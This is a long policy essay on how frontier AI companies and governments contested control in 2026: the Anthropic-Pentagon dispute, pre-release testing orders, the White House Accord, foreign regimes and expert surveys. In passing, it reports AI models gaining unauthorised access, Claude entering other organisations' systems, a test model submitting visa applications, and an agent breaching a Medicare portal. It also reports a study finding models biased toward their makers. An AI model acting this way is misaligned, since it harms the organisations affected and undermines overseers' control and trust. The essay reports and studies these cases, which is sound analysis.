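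The first step of Thompson's argument works better between countries than within one, because American courts can bind both Anthropic and the Pentagon, while no court can bind both the United States and Iran. Lin ordered the government to suspend its measures, and it appealed without asking for an emergency stay. Thompson's choice between submission and destruction leaves out the possibility that a court would restrain the government. Nine months later, Anthropic hadn't accepted Hegseth's terms, Amodei was still running the company and investors were competing to buy its shares.

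A defender of Thompson could answer that the D.C. Circuit gave the Pentagon what it most needed by refusing in April to suspend the designation. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of courts managing military technology during a war. Judges may defer to the Pentagon even more if AI becomes more important to war.

Evidence about AI also can't establish the conclusion on its own. An armed robber will probably get the money, but his victim doesn't owe it to him. Likewise, the fact that a government will use force to get its way doesn't make it right to do so, or make it wrong for a company to refuse.

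Thompson answered that he was describing how states behave, not endorsing it. He called his argument "basic and brutal" and wrote that he didn't want Anthropic to be destroyed. He distinguished his argument from that of Palmer Luckey, a founder of the weapons company Anduril, who said that elected leaders, not corporate executives, should control the military in a democracy.

This answer covers only the prediction in Thompson's essay. He also wrote that he agreed with Luckey, that he distrusted Amodei's judgement, and that he would prefer the US government to hold this kind of power. These moral and political views need their own defence. Luckey's argument defends them better, because voters can remove a president but have no say over Amodei.

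The phrase "any lawful use" came from a memo by Hegseth, not a statute written by elected officials, and the Pentagon's own lawyers would usually decide what counted as lawful. Thompson himself recalled that the NSA had been "aggressive and creative" in interpreting surveillance law, and he wished that telephone companies had resisted it as Anthropic resisted the Pentagon. He wanted Congress to address this with new laws. Until it does, a supplier's refusal is one of the few restraints on the surveillance that Amodei described, and it works only if the government is allowed to buy elsewhere but not to ruin the company that refused.

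### What the refusal shows about Anthropic

Anthropic knew about the threatened boycott two days before it refused, which makes the refusal a costly signal. A company interested only in profit would probably have signed, because the two forbidden uses brought in no known revenue and the Pentagon could have ended the dispute overnight. Anthropic might have expected that customers and recruits would admire it for refusing, or that a court would block the worst of the punishment. Both expectations proved partly right, but relying on them that week would have been reckless.

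The refusal is therefore good evidence that Anthropic's leaders meant what they said about surveillance and autonomous weapons. It is much weaker evidence about whether they want to rival the state, because a company with that ambition would also have refused. What Anthropic offered is more useful for telling conviction from ambition. It gave up most of its restrictions, allowed offensive cyber operations and publicly accepted that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions". It also supplied Claude in a form that it could neither monitor nor switch off, whereas a company that wanted power over the military would have tried hard to keep the ability to switch it off. The best evidence of ambition is the suggestion that officers could phone for exceptions, but this concerned only the two prohibited uses.

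Anthropic's lawsuits are weaker evidence for the same conclusion. The company asked one part of the state to restrain another, partly to regain the right to compete for government contracts. Any company with billions of dollars at stake would have sued, even one that expected to outgrow governments later. But Anthropic has also accepted the authority of the judges who ruled against it, and has responded to defeat by filing another petition.

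Other people in the industry seem to have feared the precedent more than they feared Anthropic. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in their personal capacities. Dean Ball, who now works for OpenAI, signed another, and 149 former judges signed a separate one. The court listed only one brief supporting the government, from a fellow at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump.

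Anthropic asked in court for the rights of an ordinary contractor while Amodei, its chief executive, was saying publicly that AI is far from an ordinary product. These positions are in tension, because no government would let a private company sell nuclear weapons, for example, under its own terms of service. Amodei's June proposal partly resolves the tension, since it would let the government block dangerous models under published rules, with a right of appeal. In that respect he was willing to give officials more power over Anthropic than Hegseth had asked for, but he would not allow the two uses that Hegseth wanted.

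## Agreements between the companies and governments

While Anthropic fought the Pentagon in court, its executives were talking to other officials about Claude Mythos. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public, because it was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. The company gave it to a few dozen organisations that maintain widely used software, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, so that they could fix flaws before attackers had a similar model.

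Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported that month that Mythos had completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in three of ten attempts. No earlier model had completed it. In Washington, the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the chairman of the Federal Reserve, Jerome Powell, called in the heads of large banks to warn them.

No American law required Anthropic to show Mythos to the government or to ask before sharing it, but officials wanted a say. According to The Wall Street Journal, the White House objected at the end of April to Anthropic's plan to give about 70 more organisations access. Some officials were worried about security. Others feared that Anthropic didn't have enough computing power to serve them without slowing down the government's own use of the model, which the government relied on Anthropic to provide because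 it couldn't build an equivalent itself.

### How officials get to see a model

Officials could already test models before release through CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office. CAISI had worked with OpenAI and Anthropic under voluntary agreements since 2024, and it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. It cannot require companies to provide a model, so it tests the ones they choose to share.

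Trump was due to sign a stronger order on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks raised concerns, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's briefing. On 2 June he signed a weaker one. Law firms' summaries for their clients describe a process with four steps:

1. The Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, write a classified test of how well models can carry out cyberattacks. They also choose the score above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* gives their deadline as 60 days.
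2. The NSA runs the test, a role that Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) counts as part of this administration's first direct involvement in evaluating models before release.
3. The developer of a covered model gives the government access before the public gets it, for up to 30 days, as Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) explains.
4. The developer decides whether to release the model. Trump expressly disclaimed any authority to license or pre-clear models, according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*.

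If the test were published, it would soon end up in training data, and it would show foreign governments which attacks the NSA takes seriously. But because the test is secret, outsiders can't check whether officials treat two equally capable models alike, which is one of the protections Anthropic asked for that same month.

The government has authority in this process only if the developer consents. But it did not need Anthropic's consent to impose export controls on the company's models in June, so developers deciding whether to volunteer a model now know that officials can also act without their agreement. Skadden warned clients that the voluntary framework could become the basis for more substantial federal oversight.

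Officials finished the detailed framework in August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, but it was still secret in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). The NSA's deputy director wanted access to "all" models but did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). The public therefore cannot know whether a developer has refused.

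A developer's reason for agreeing is easier to see. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) describes technology companies offering ideas on safety to keep their federal contracts. In return, the NSA gets a month with a model that finds unknown flaws. This is valuable even if the test reveals no danger, because the agency breaks into foreign networks as well as protecting American ones.

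On 9 September, 28 organisations asked Trump to publish the framework. They ranged from Americans for Prosperity, a conservative group that campaigns for small government, to the left-leaning Center for American Progress. Their letter, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), accepted that some details had to stay secret. But it argued that whoever sees a model first can deny or restrict everyone else's access, and that sharing the rules with only the largest companies could lead to regulatory capture.

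Their fear about access goes beyond the powers Trump claimed in the order, but the June export controls make it reasonable. I would put more weight on the point about capture, because a small developer can't plan a release around rules it isn't allowed to read.

### The White House Accord

By the end of September, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed tests in which their models gained access they weren't supposed to have. Anthropic had reported four cases of Claude entering other organisations' systems without authorisation. Several of the companies' leaders had also just said that AI development should slow down. On 29 September Trump invited them to the White House, where they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Trump's term for AI).

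*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the people who signed with Trump: Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Sam Altman was giving a keynote at an OpenAI event that day. The document is titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" and is one page long, plus signatures.

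Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes most of the text. Each company promised to do four things:

- monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release, with attention to cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and hacking by the models themselves;
- have an internal team check that this monitoring works and that someone fixes any problems;
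- have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess the same thing;
- have an independent committee of the board receive the reports and make sure that problems get fixed.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards.

The audit is the weak point because the auditor assesses whether the controls "are operating as intended", and the company decides what they are intended to do. A developer with weak controls would pass as long as they worked as designed. The company also chooses and pays its auditor. Accountants have long had this conflict of interest, and in 2002, after Arthur Andersen had approved Enron's accounts, Congress created a board to inspect the auditors of public companies. The signatories did not promise any similar inspection of their auditors.

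Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. It creates no legal duties, though the signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Trump also compared it to "a constitution", but courts cannot enforce the accord as they can a constitution. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility". Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls it in many ways a positive step but says it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

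### From promises to deadlines

Trump assigned the follow-up to a group of officials called the Super Intelligence Force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. One vice chair is Emil Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon and wrote the memo justifying the company's designation. Another is Scott Kupor, a former managing partner of Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm whose founders gave $50 million to fight AI regulation in the 2026 elections.

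The group first acted after a model that Anthropic was testing submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman. The officials told every AI company to report and fix such behaviour at once. They warned that late reports and inadequate fixes would "not be tolerated", but named no penalty. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) calls the directive a rare attempt by the Trump administration to exert more power over the developers.

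The Super Intelligence Force adopted a charter on 15 October 2026 that gave it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), the group also commissioned a report on AI risks from the president's science advisers but did not discuss new laws. Michael is to build the system through which the companies report incidents, and what happened to Anthropic may deter them from refusing him.

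On 3 December the same officials met the companies, with SpaceX now representing xAI, and agreed on dates. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out the White House's list:

| What each company promised | By when | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| An internal team to monitor model safety | 31 December 2026 | How much power the team has |
| An outside auditor | 31 December 2026 | When the auditor must finish |
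| A plan and timetable for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 | How soon the controls must work |
| Minimum internal standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 | How strict the minimum is |
| A meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance | 31 January 2027, as an aim | What follows if the committee finds a failure |

The companies will therefore hire their auditors a month before they need standards for the audits. That order is workable because auditors need time to learn the systems, but people outside the companies will learn little from the December deadline. In *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, LaCasse describes the deadlines as binding but adds that nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed them. Stan more accurately describes them as voluntary.

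President Biden obtained similar promises in 2023. *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (White House, 2023) records that seven companies made voluntary commitments in July and eight more in September. Five of the six signatories of Trump's accord were among them and had already promised to let outsiders test their systems before release. In October 2023 Biden added a legal duty, using the Defense Production Act to order developers to report their largest training runs, but Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

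### Reading six signatures

The companies gave up almost nothing by signing the accord, so their signatures, like their lobbying budgets, are poor evidence of what they believe about the state. I don't think they got these mild terms by outbargaining the White House, because at least three of the developers had publicly requested more supervision than they got. Anthropic had asked that summer for a federal power to block releases, OpenAI for compulsory evaluations, and Hassabis for tests that would become compulsory later. Trump had resisted calls for new safety rules, and the stronger draft order in May reportedly failed because of Sacks, who was arguing against Anthropic's kind of regulation. Some of the developers may have asked for strict rules expecting not to get them, but even that wouldn't show that they had power over the president.

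The agreements are better evidence that the government relies on what the companies know. Officials wrote their own test for cyberattacks, where the NSA has decades of experience, but to judge whether a model does what its makers intend, they asked the companies to set their own standards and report their own failures. This reliance can fail badly. Information Age reported in November that an OpenAI agent had breached an Australian Medicare portal in June 2026 and that the Australian government did not hear of it until September.

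Anthropic probably gained the most from signing the accord. Its chief executive sat at Trump's table seven months after Trump had ordered every agency to stop using the company's products. Anthropic did not concede anything it had refused the Pentagon, because the accord doesn't cover military use.

### Control without ownership

The term "soft nationalisation" means that a government gains control over a company without buying it, and it fits the June export controls better than it fits the accord. In *Soft Nationalization* (2024), Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke argued that the US government would add such controls one at a time as AI became more important to national security, and would probably not take over the companies.

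The prediction has held up well. By December 2026, US officials could often see a model before the public did, had demanded incident reports, and had once stopped a company from selling its best products. But they had hardly any ability to direct the developers. They did not choose the companies' board members, approve training runs or decide what the researchers worked on.

In May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). The eight included OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, but not Anthropic. Because the Pentagon now has several suppliers instead of one, it can drop any company that objects to a mission. This makes it harder for companies to refuse and gives officials much of the control that ownership would.

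Supporters of soft nationalisation have a serious case. Unlike the heads of AI companies, officials answer to elected leaders. Intelligence agencies can help protect a model from foreign spies better than a company can alone. A government can also make every developer slow down at once, which the companies could not agree to do among themselves without risking an antitrust case. It can do this while the companies keep competing and covering the costs, whereas an outright takeover might drive away the researchers.

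Supporters of informal control tend to overlook how hard it is to challenge. Anthropic could take the Pentagon to court because Hegseth had made a formal designation under a particular law. If a company hands over a model because officials hinted at consequences, the handover is officially voluntary, and the company has no decision to appeal. A written scheme like Amodei's would at least produce decisions that companies could appeal.

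Dean Ball has warned against a government monopoly on access to the most capable AI. This fits his broader argument that rulers become dangerous when they no longer need the cooperation of soldiers, officials and taxpayers. If only the government had the best models, citizens would have no comparable AI for checking its claims, defending themselves in court or detecting its surveillance of them.

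A 30-day preview is far from a monopoly, but its importance depends on how often new models appear. If a developer releases a better model every *n* days, and the government sees each one *w* days early, then

share of the time that the government has a better model than the public = w ÷ n (as long as w is no longer than n)

If a developer releases one model a year, a 30-day preview puts the government ahead of the public 8% of the time. With a release every two months, the figure is 50%, and with monthly releases the government is always ahead. The developer has each model for even longer, so the public would be behind both. Faster progress would therefore bring the effect of this modest rule closer to what Ball fears, even if no official asked for more power.

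### The G7, Britain and the G20

Leaders of other democracies have much less control over the developers than the US government has. When executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined the G7 summit in France in June 2026, six of the seven member governments had no frontier developer of their own. Those six needed the executives to tell them what to expect. They also needed the US government, because American export controls showed that same month that it could cut foreigners off from an American model.

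The invitation is therefore good evidence that those governments depend on the companies' knowledge, but much weaker evidence that the companies' power rivals that of states. Executives who attend a summit don't vote on what the leaders declare, and Altman used this one to tell the leaders to keep their responsibilities.

Britain has relied on friendly agreements. In 2025, its government signed memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI on using AI in public services and sharing safety information. Neither memorandum is legally binding. The government's AI Security Institute gets to test models such as Mythos early, and the companies get a large customer and some evidence that outsiders have examined their models.

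In December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and others also signed the Dumfries House Principles, ten commitments that grew out of a meeting with King Charles III in Scotland. The signatories promised that their models would be "safe, honest and transparent by design" and always under human control. The Ditchley Foundation, a nonprofit that holds conferences on relations between Britain and the United States, drafted the text. LaCasse found it unclear whether the principles are binding. They probably are not, because neither the foundation nor the King has the power to fine a company.

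International agreements have been just as loose. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes the summer's meetings, including a United Nations dialogue in Geneva in July, as part of a growing split between the United States and China. Yet all G20 members, including China and Russia, endorsed American-backed principles that favour light regulation and advise against creating new regulatory agencies. The principles aren't binding either, and they go against what several of the developers had asked for, since Altman wanted an international forum and Hassabis wanted a new standards body.

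### Chinese developers and the party-state

Chinese law leaves developers much less to negotiate with the government. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration if their services could influence public opinion. Their systems' answers must uphold "core socialist values". A 2017 law requires organisations to support the state's intelligence work, so the government can legally demand the kind of access that the NSA has to request.

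The Chinese state also sometimes takes small ownership stakes, such as the roughly 1% that state investors hold in subsidiaries of ByteDance and Alibaba. These stakes can carry a board seat and a say over content, which gives officials influence inside the company for very little money. Porcaro's idea of taking only Anthropic's special voting shares would work similarly, although no American official is known to have tried it.

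China and the United States differ most in what happens to a company that defies the government. In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, publicly criticised China's financial regulators. Within two weeks they stopped the share sale of his payments company, Ant Group, which would have been the largest in history. Anthropic defied the US defence secretary in February 2026 and still completed its own record share sale that November. A judge had blocked much of the government's punishment of the company, and investors were willing to bet that other judges would do the same.

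The party's control over Chinese companies doesn't extend to every model they make. Several of the best Chinese models are open-weight, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, and Beijing has encouraged their release because they spread Chinese technology abroad. If Chinese officials decided that Kimi K3 was dangerous, they could shut down Moonshot within days, but people around the world would keep running the model. Washington has weaker legal powers over American developers, but most of their best models stay on servers that are subject to court orders or export rules.

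## Surveys, interviews and text studies of company power

Researchers have studied the balance of power between AI companies and governments by surveying experts, interviewing policy specialists, and analysing hearings, news reports and letters to regulators. Most of this work measures how companies influence policy or what outsiders expect to happen. None of these researchers asked the people who run frontier labs what they believe about the state, so the results are better evidence of the companies' power than of their intentions.

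### What foreign-policy experts expect

The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) surveyed about 350 foreign-policy experts in the spring of 2026. Almost 70% expect frontier labs to be the most powerful nonstate actors by 2035, and 75% expect nonstate actors to gain leverage over the state, according to Brandt and Segal's *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*. Only 5% expect domestic institutions such as regulators and courts to keep up with AI.

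The wording of CFR's questionnaire, *AI and the Next Global Order*, supports weaker conclusions. CFR asked which type of nonstate actor would "gain the most leverage from AI", and an actor can gain a lot of leverage without becoming the most powerful. One answer combined frontier labs with large technology firms, so someone who expected Amazon to thrive and Anthropic to fail would have chosen it too. The 75% is also hard to interpret because CFR told respondents to count armed groups and criminal networks as nonstate actors, so a person who mainly feared terrorists with AI would have agreed that nonstate actors will gain leverage.

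Since the two groups make up 70% and 75% of respondents, at least 45% of respondents must expect both that nonstate actors will gain on states and that technology companies will gain the most. But even they may not believe that a company could outmatch a state, since companies could have more leverage than they do today and still have much less than a government.

Brandt and Segal's *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* describes a survey for which CFR emailed its individual and corporate members and a network of foreign-policy institutes. 362 people replied, and 84% of those who gave their location were in North America. The survey's weakest point is that 119 people stopped before the questions about leverage, so the headline percentages are based on roughly 240 people who chose to finish.

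The respondents were also old. Of those who gave an age, 41% were 65 or over. This seems to matter less. Brandt and Segal report that 46% of all respondents expect only a few actors to be able to build frontier AI in 2035. The share was 61% among those aged 35 to 49 and 32% among the oldest group. Weighting the three main age groups equally would raise the overall figure only to about 49%.

The other 54% expect dozens of actors to have that ability, and very few respondents chose a position in between. Respondents are therefore split almost evenly over whether rivals can catch up with the leading labs, and Carvalho's argument is weakest on this question.

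CFR also asked what would happen if a government nationalised a leading lab, and more than 60% of respondents said nationalisation would concentrate AI capabilities. CFR didn't ask how likely nationalisation was, so the survey doesn't show whether experts expect states to take control of the companies.

### Public trust in companies and governments

Polls suggest that most people in the United States and Britain want more regulation of AI. Brandt and Segal cite a March 2026 poll in which 74% of Americans thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, by Birhane, Angius and colleagues, cites a British survey in which 72% wanted stronger regulation before they would feel comfortable with the technology.

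In the Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 62% of American adults had little or no confidence that the government would regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or no confidence that companies would develop and use it responsibly. The roughly one thousand AI experts Pew surveyed also distrusted both about equally.

Regulating well and behaving responsibly are different tasks, so the three-point difference doesn't mean that the public trusts companies more than the government. Pew asked these questions in 2024, before the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic and the Hugging Face break-in, either of which could have changed people's views since.

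### How companies influence policy

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, interviewed 17 policy experts in January and February 2024. They defined regulatory capture as a policy outcome against the public interest that results from industry influence, so successful lobbying for a good law doesn't count. Most interviewees did not think American AI policy was captured at the time, though many worried about how much influence the industry had.

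The researchers showed each expert a list of ways to influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI. In 15 of the 17 interviews, experts named agenda-setting, which means influencing what problems officials discuss and what solutions they consider normal. Thirteen named direct advocacy, such as private meetings, ten named influence over academics, and nine named control of information. Seven named the media and seven named the high status of people in the industry, according to the published abstract by Wei and colleagues.

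Most interviewees feared that companies would get weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation to hold back competitors, and one of those thought the idea "just simply doesn't apply when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs". This is some evidence against David Sacks's charge that the labs want safety rules to shut out rivals. But a former congressional staffer suggested that a large company may want the law to require what it already does, so that only its competitors have to spend more. Anthropic's support for SB 53 fits this description.

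Wei and colleagues did not contact anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI, so their counts reflect outsiders' impressions. The counts also measure how many experts mentioned a channel, not how well it works. Only four experts mentioned donations, but donations became much larger in 2026. The researchers left out private threats against policymakers because they considered these threats less relevant in the United States, a choice that is harder to defend after Leading the Future's campaign against Alex Bores.

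Birhane and colleagues sorted such tactics into 27 mechanisms, from lobbying to retaliation against whistleblowers, and found 249 instances in 100 news articles. Two people labelled each article separately, then discussed their disagreements. Before the discussion, they had chosen exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had no mechanisms in common for 35, so the results depended heavily on the discussion.

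The choice of articles is an even bigger problem. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the 25 articles from a private forum where researchers shared news, but in only 3% of the 75 articles from Reuters. News reports also leave out private conversations that were never disclosed. The list of mechanisms is a useful guide to what to look for, but the counts mostly measure news coverage. Birhane and colleagues do not claim to measure how much capture there is.

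### Arguments and evidence put to officials

Agenda-setting is hard to detect in lobbying reports but may be visible in hearing transcripts. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) analysed 15 hours of testimony from six Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024. Three ideas recurred: AI will bring enormous benefits, nobody can stop it, and American companies must build it to protect American values.

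Senators sometimes repeated these ideas without the witnesses' reservations. Sam Altman testified that AI might one day help cure cancer but that OpenAI's systems couldn't yet. At the next hearing Richard Blumenthal, the subcommittee's chairman, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses". He also said of a pause in AI development, "I don't think it's going to happen."

This doesn't show that the companies gave Blumenthal those beliefs, because he could have got them from newspapers or his own staff. Leach also coded the transcripts alone, so we don't know whether another reader would have found the same three ideas. The paper describes the participants as overwhelmingly from the technology industry, but its appendix lists 21 witnesses and labels only eight purely as industry. Two more, Gary Marcus and Yoshua Bengio, are labelled partly as industry but are well known for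 warning about AI. Altman also used the first hearing to ask for a licensing agency, which fits poorly with the idea that the industry's story served to keep the government out.

In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) argue that companies can use safety work to weaken oversight. They build on legal scholar Tim Wu's distinction between avoiding an existing law and changing a future one. For example, a messaging company that can't read its users' encrypted messages can't hand them over to investigators, so encryption spares it legal costs as well as protecting privacy.

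AI evaluations can affect future laws in a less obvious way. A company that points out that the science of testing AI is young and offers to develop it voluntarily can become an authority on what the tests should measure, while lawmakers wait for the science to mature. One of Yew and Judge's examples is Anthropic's 2024 response to SB 1047, in which Amodei cited the "nascency" of the science as a reason not to legislate too prescriptively too early.

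Yew and Judge make an argument rather than study a sample, and they don't claim that the safety techniques fail to protect people. Their approach can't distinguish a company that exploits safety research from one that believes in it, because both would publish evaluations and acknowledge that the science is immature. A company's later actions are more informative. Amodei later proposed a federal power to block releases, which counts against the suspicion of exploitation in his case. The White House Accord fits Yew and Judge's argument much better, since it lets companies decide what their safety controls are supposed to achieve.

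In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) compared citations in 2,664 public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. At equal length, comments from universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations contained between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many citations as comments from businesses. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses. If companies do win arguments with technical knowledge, one might expect their comments to cite more research than this.

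Commenters of every kind except individuals often cited their own organisation's work, but 38 of them, or 5%, made 55% of all self-citations. Thirteen of the 38 were civil society groups and ten were businesses, so this is not mainly an industry practice.

Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone give little support to the theory that companies overwhelm regulators with information. They did not measure whether regulators acted on the evidence. Their business category also includes firms of every kind, so it is weak evidence about the five frontier developers. A lab's main advantage is its unpublished knowledge, which it can't cite. The experts who told Wei and colleagues that companies control information could therefore be right even if businesses cite very little.

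### How AI systems discuss their makers

AI companies can also reach the public directly through their products, which Amodei has warned a company might use to brainwash its consumers. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) tested whether models play down the controversies of the company that made them, which would be a much milder form of influence. They published their hypotheses and method in advance, then asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories, using 25 prompt templates. Other AI models graded how favourable each answer was.

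A simple comparison of grades would be misleading, because some companies have worse scandals and some models are kinder to everyone. Finke and Casper's statistical model adjusts for both. Roughly, it works like this:

partiality = (own models' grade on own company − own models' grade on other companies) − (rival models' grade on that company − rival models' grade on other companies)

Suppose, with invented grades from 0 to 1, that a company's models average 0.60 on its own stories and 0.50 on everyone else's, while rival models average 0.45 and 0.50 on the same stories. The company's partiality is then 0.10 − (−0.05), or 0.15. That is about what Finke and Casper found for xAI:

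| Company | Partiality | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 | 0.135 to 0.161 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 | 0.065 to 0.099 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 | 0.031 to 0.064 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 | 0.023 to 0.048 |
| Alibaba | 0.004 | −0.015 to 0.022 |
| Meta | −0.003 | −0.017 to 0.012 |
| Google | −0.011 | −0.025 to 0.002 |

The effect is clear for the first four companies and absent, or too small to detect, for the other three. On the graders' five-point scale, it is about 0.6 points for xAI and 0.14 for OpenAI, which is too small for anyone to notice in a single conversation.

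The weakest point is that the experiment doesn't reveal the cause. A company might have trained its models to protect its reputation, or the models might have picked up the habit from documents that its employees wrote. Finke and Casper also consider whether a model could develop the tendency on its own. In all four companies with an effect, the newest model was the least partial, which is not what one would expect if the companies were deliberately building this in and getting better at it. (Newer models may also be better at recognising a test.)

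The results are therefore poor evidence that any developer is trying to control public opinion, but better evidence that a developer could bias its models slightly without most users noticing. Finke and Casper did not measure whether the answers changed anyone's mind.

### What people inside the labs believe

This research includes few lab employees. Ten per cent of the CFR respondents who gave their background, about 23 people, worked in AI labs or infrastructure, and Brandt and Segal don't report their answers separately. The employees' petition to pace AI development can't show what lab employees think overall, because those who disagreed with it didn't sign. Neither can Teslo's guess about how many people in AI safety support a handover.

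An anonymous survey of staff could replace that guess. Employees might hesitate to admit an unpopular view, but political scientists have a method for such questions, called a list experiment. Researchers give half the sample a list of harmless statements and the other half the same list plus a sensitive one, such as "AI should eventually govern". Each person reports only how many statements they agree with, so nobody reveals which ones. Then

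share who agree with the sensitive statement = average count for the longer list − average count for the shorter list

With 500 people in each half and a typical spread of answers (a standard deviation of one statement), the margin of error would be about 12 percentage points. That is precise enough to distinguish a third of the staff holding the view from almost nobody holding it, but not 30% from 40%.

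The method wouldn't work for the leaders. Not counting the boards and Anthropic's other co-founders, fewer than a dozen people control the five companies' most important decisions, and an average over so few would be almost meaningless. Researchers could still interview them, but their answers would have the same weakness as their public statements.

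## Competing readings of the companies' intentions, tested against the evidence

On 2 December 2026, Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) quoted two Axios journalists who thought AI builders "don't trust themselves, or each other" to control what they are making. It then suggested that the companies might just want rules that "block new competitors". Other observers see a sales pitch, deference to the government, a bid for power, or a race that no company can quit on its own. These six readings overlap, but each, if true, would make some conduct more likely than the others would.

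### Fear of the technology

Jacob Coxon, a researcher, left Anthropic in September 2026 and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI do what people intend, publicly agreed. Axios reported that he wrote, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" and put the chance above 10% within a decade.

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) thinks it is easy to tell whether the leaders are sincere. Amodei was debating the dangers of superintelligence in October 2013, when he didn't work in technology and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed. People outside the companies worry too. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power.

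The 2013 debate is better evidence than the survey, because Amodei can't have invented the worry to sell the products of a company he founded eight years later. The survey shows the worry is reasonable, but not that any particular executive has it. Neither shows that fear drives what the companies do now. Coxon thinks the people building AI are sincere and that their companies are behaving irresponsibly.

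If the companies' leaders fear AI, we would expect them to ask for rules that bind their own companies, give up money to keep their limits, and write the same things in private as in public. It is less obvious why they would build what they fear. Anthropic calls building it "a calculated bet", reasoning that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have careful developers at the front (quoted in Lansing 2026, *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*). That could be true, but the argument would justify almost any amount of building, so the fact that Anthropic builds AI is not evidence that it believes the argument.

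### Profit and the writing of rules

In October 2025, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark published an essay that called AI "a real and mysterious creature". David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, replied that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He blamed the company for state laws that he said were damaging start-ups. Gizmodo pointed out that Sacks made much of his fortune investing in technology companies. That gave him an interest of his own, though it doesn't make him wrong.

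The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026) cites the Civil Aeronautics Board, which never approved a new major airline in 40 years, as a precedent. But the board could reject an airline because it thought the public didn't need another one, and none of the labs' proposals would let a regulator reject a model for that reason. A newcomer would have to pay for tests that its rivals might have helped write, but it could pass them.

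Some non-conservatives share this suspicion. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, thinks Trump is foolish to say that no regulation is needed, but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to supply the solution. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, notes that the warnings came just as cheaper Chinese open-weight models were eroding the American labs' commercial lead. The timing hints at a commercial motive, but better Chinese models would also worry someone who sincerely feared a race.

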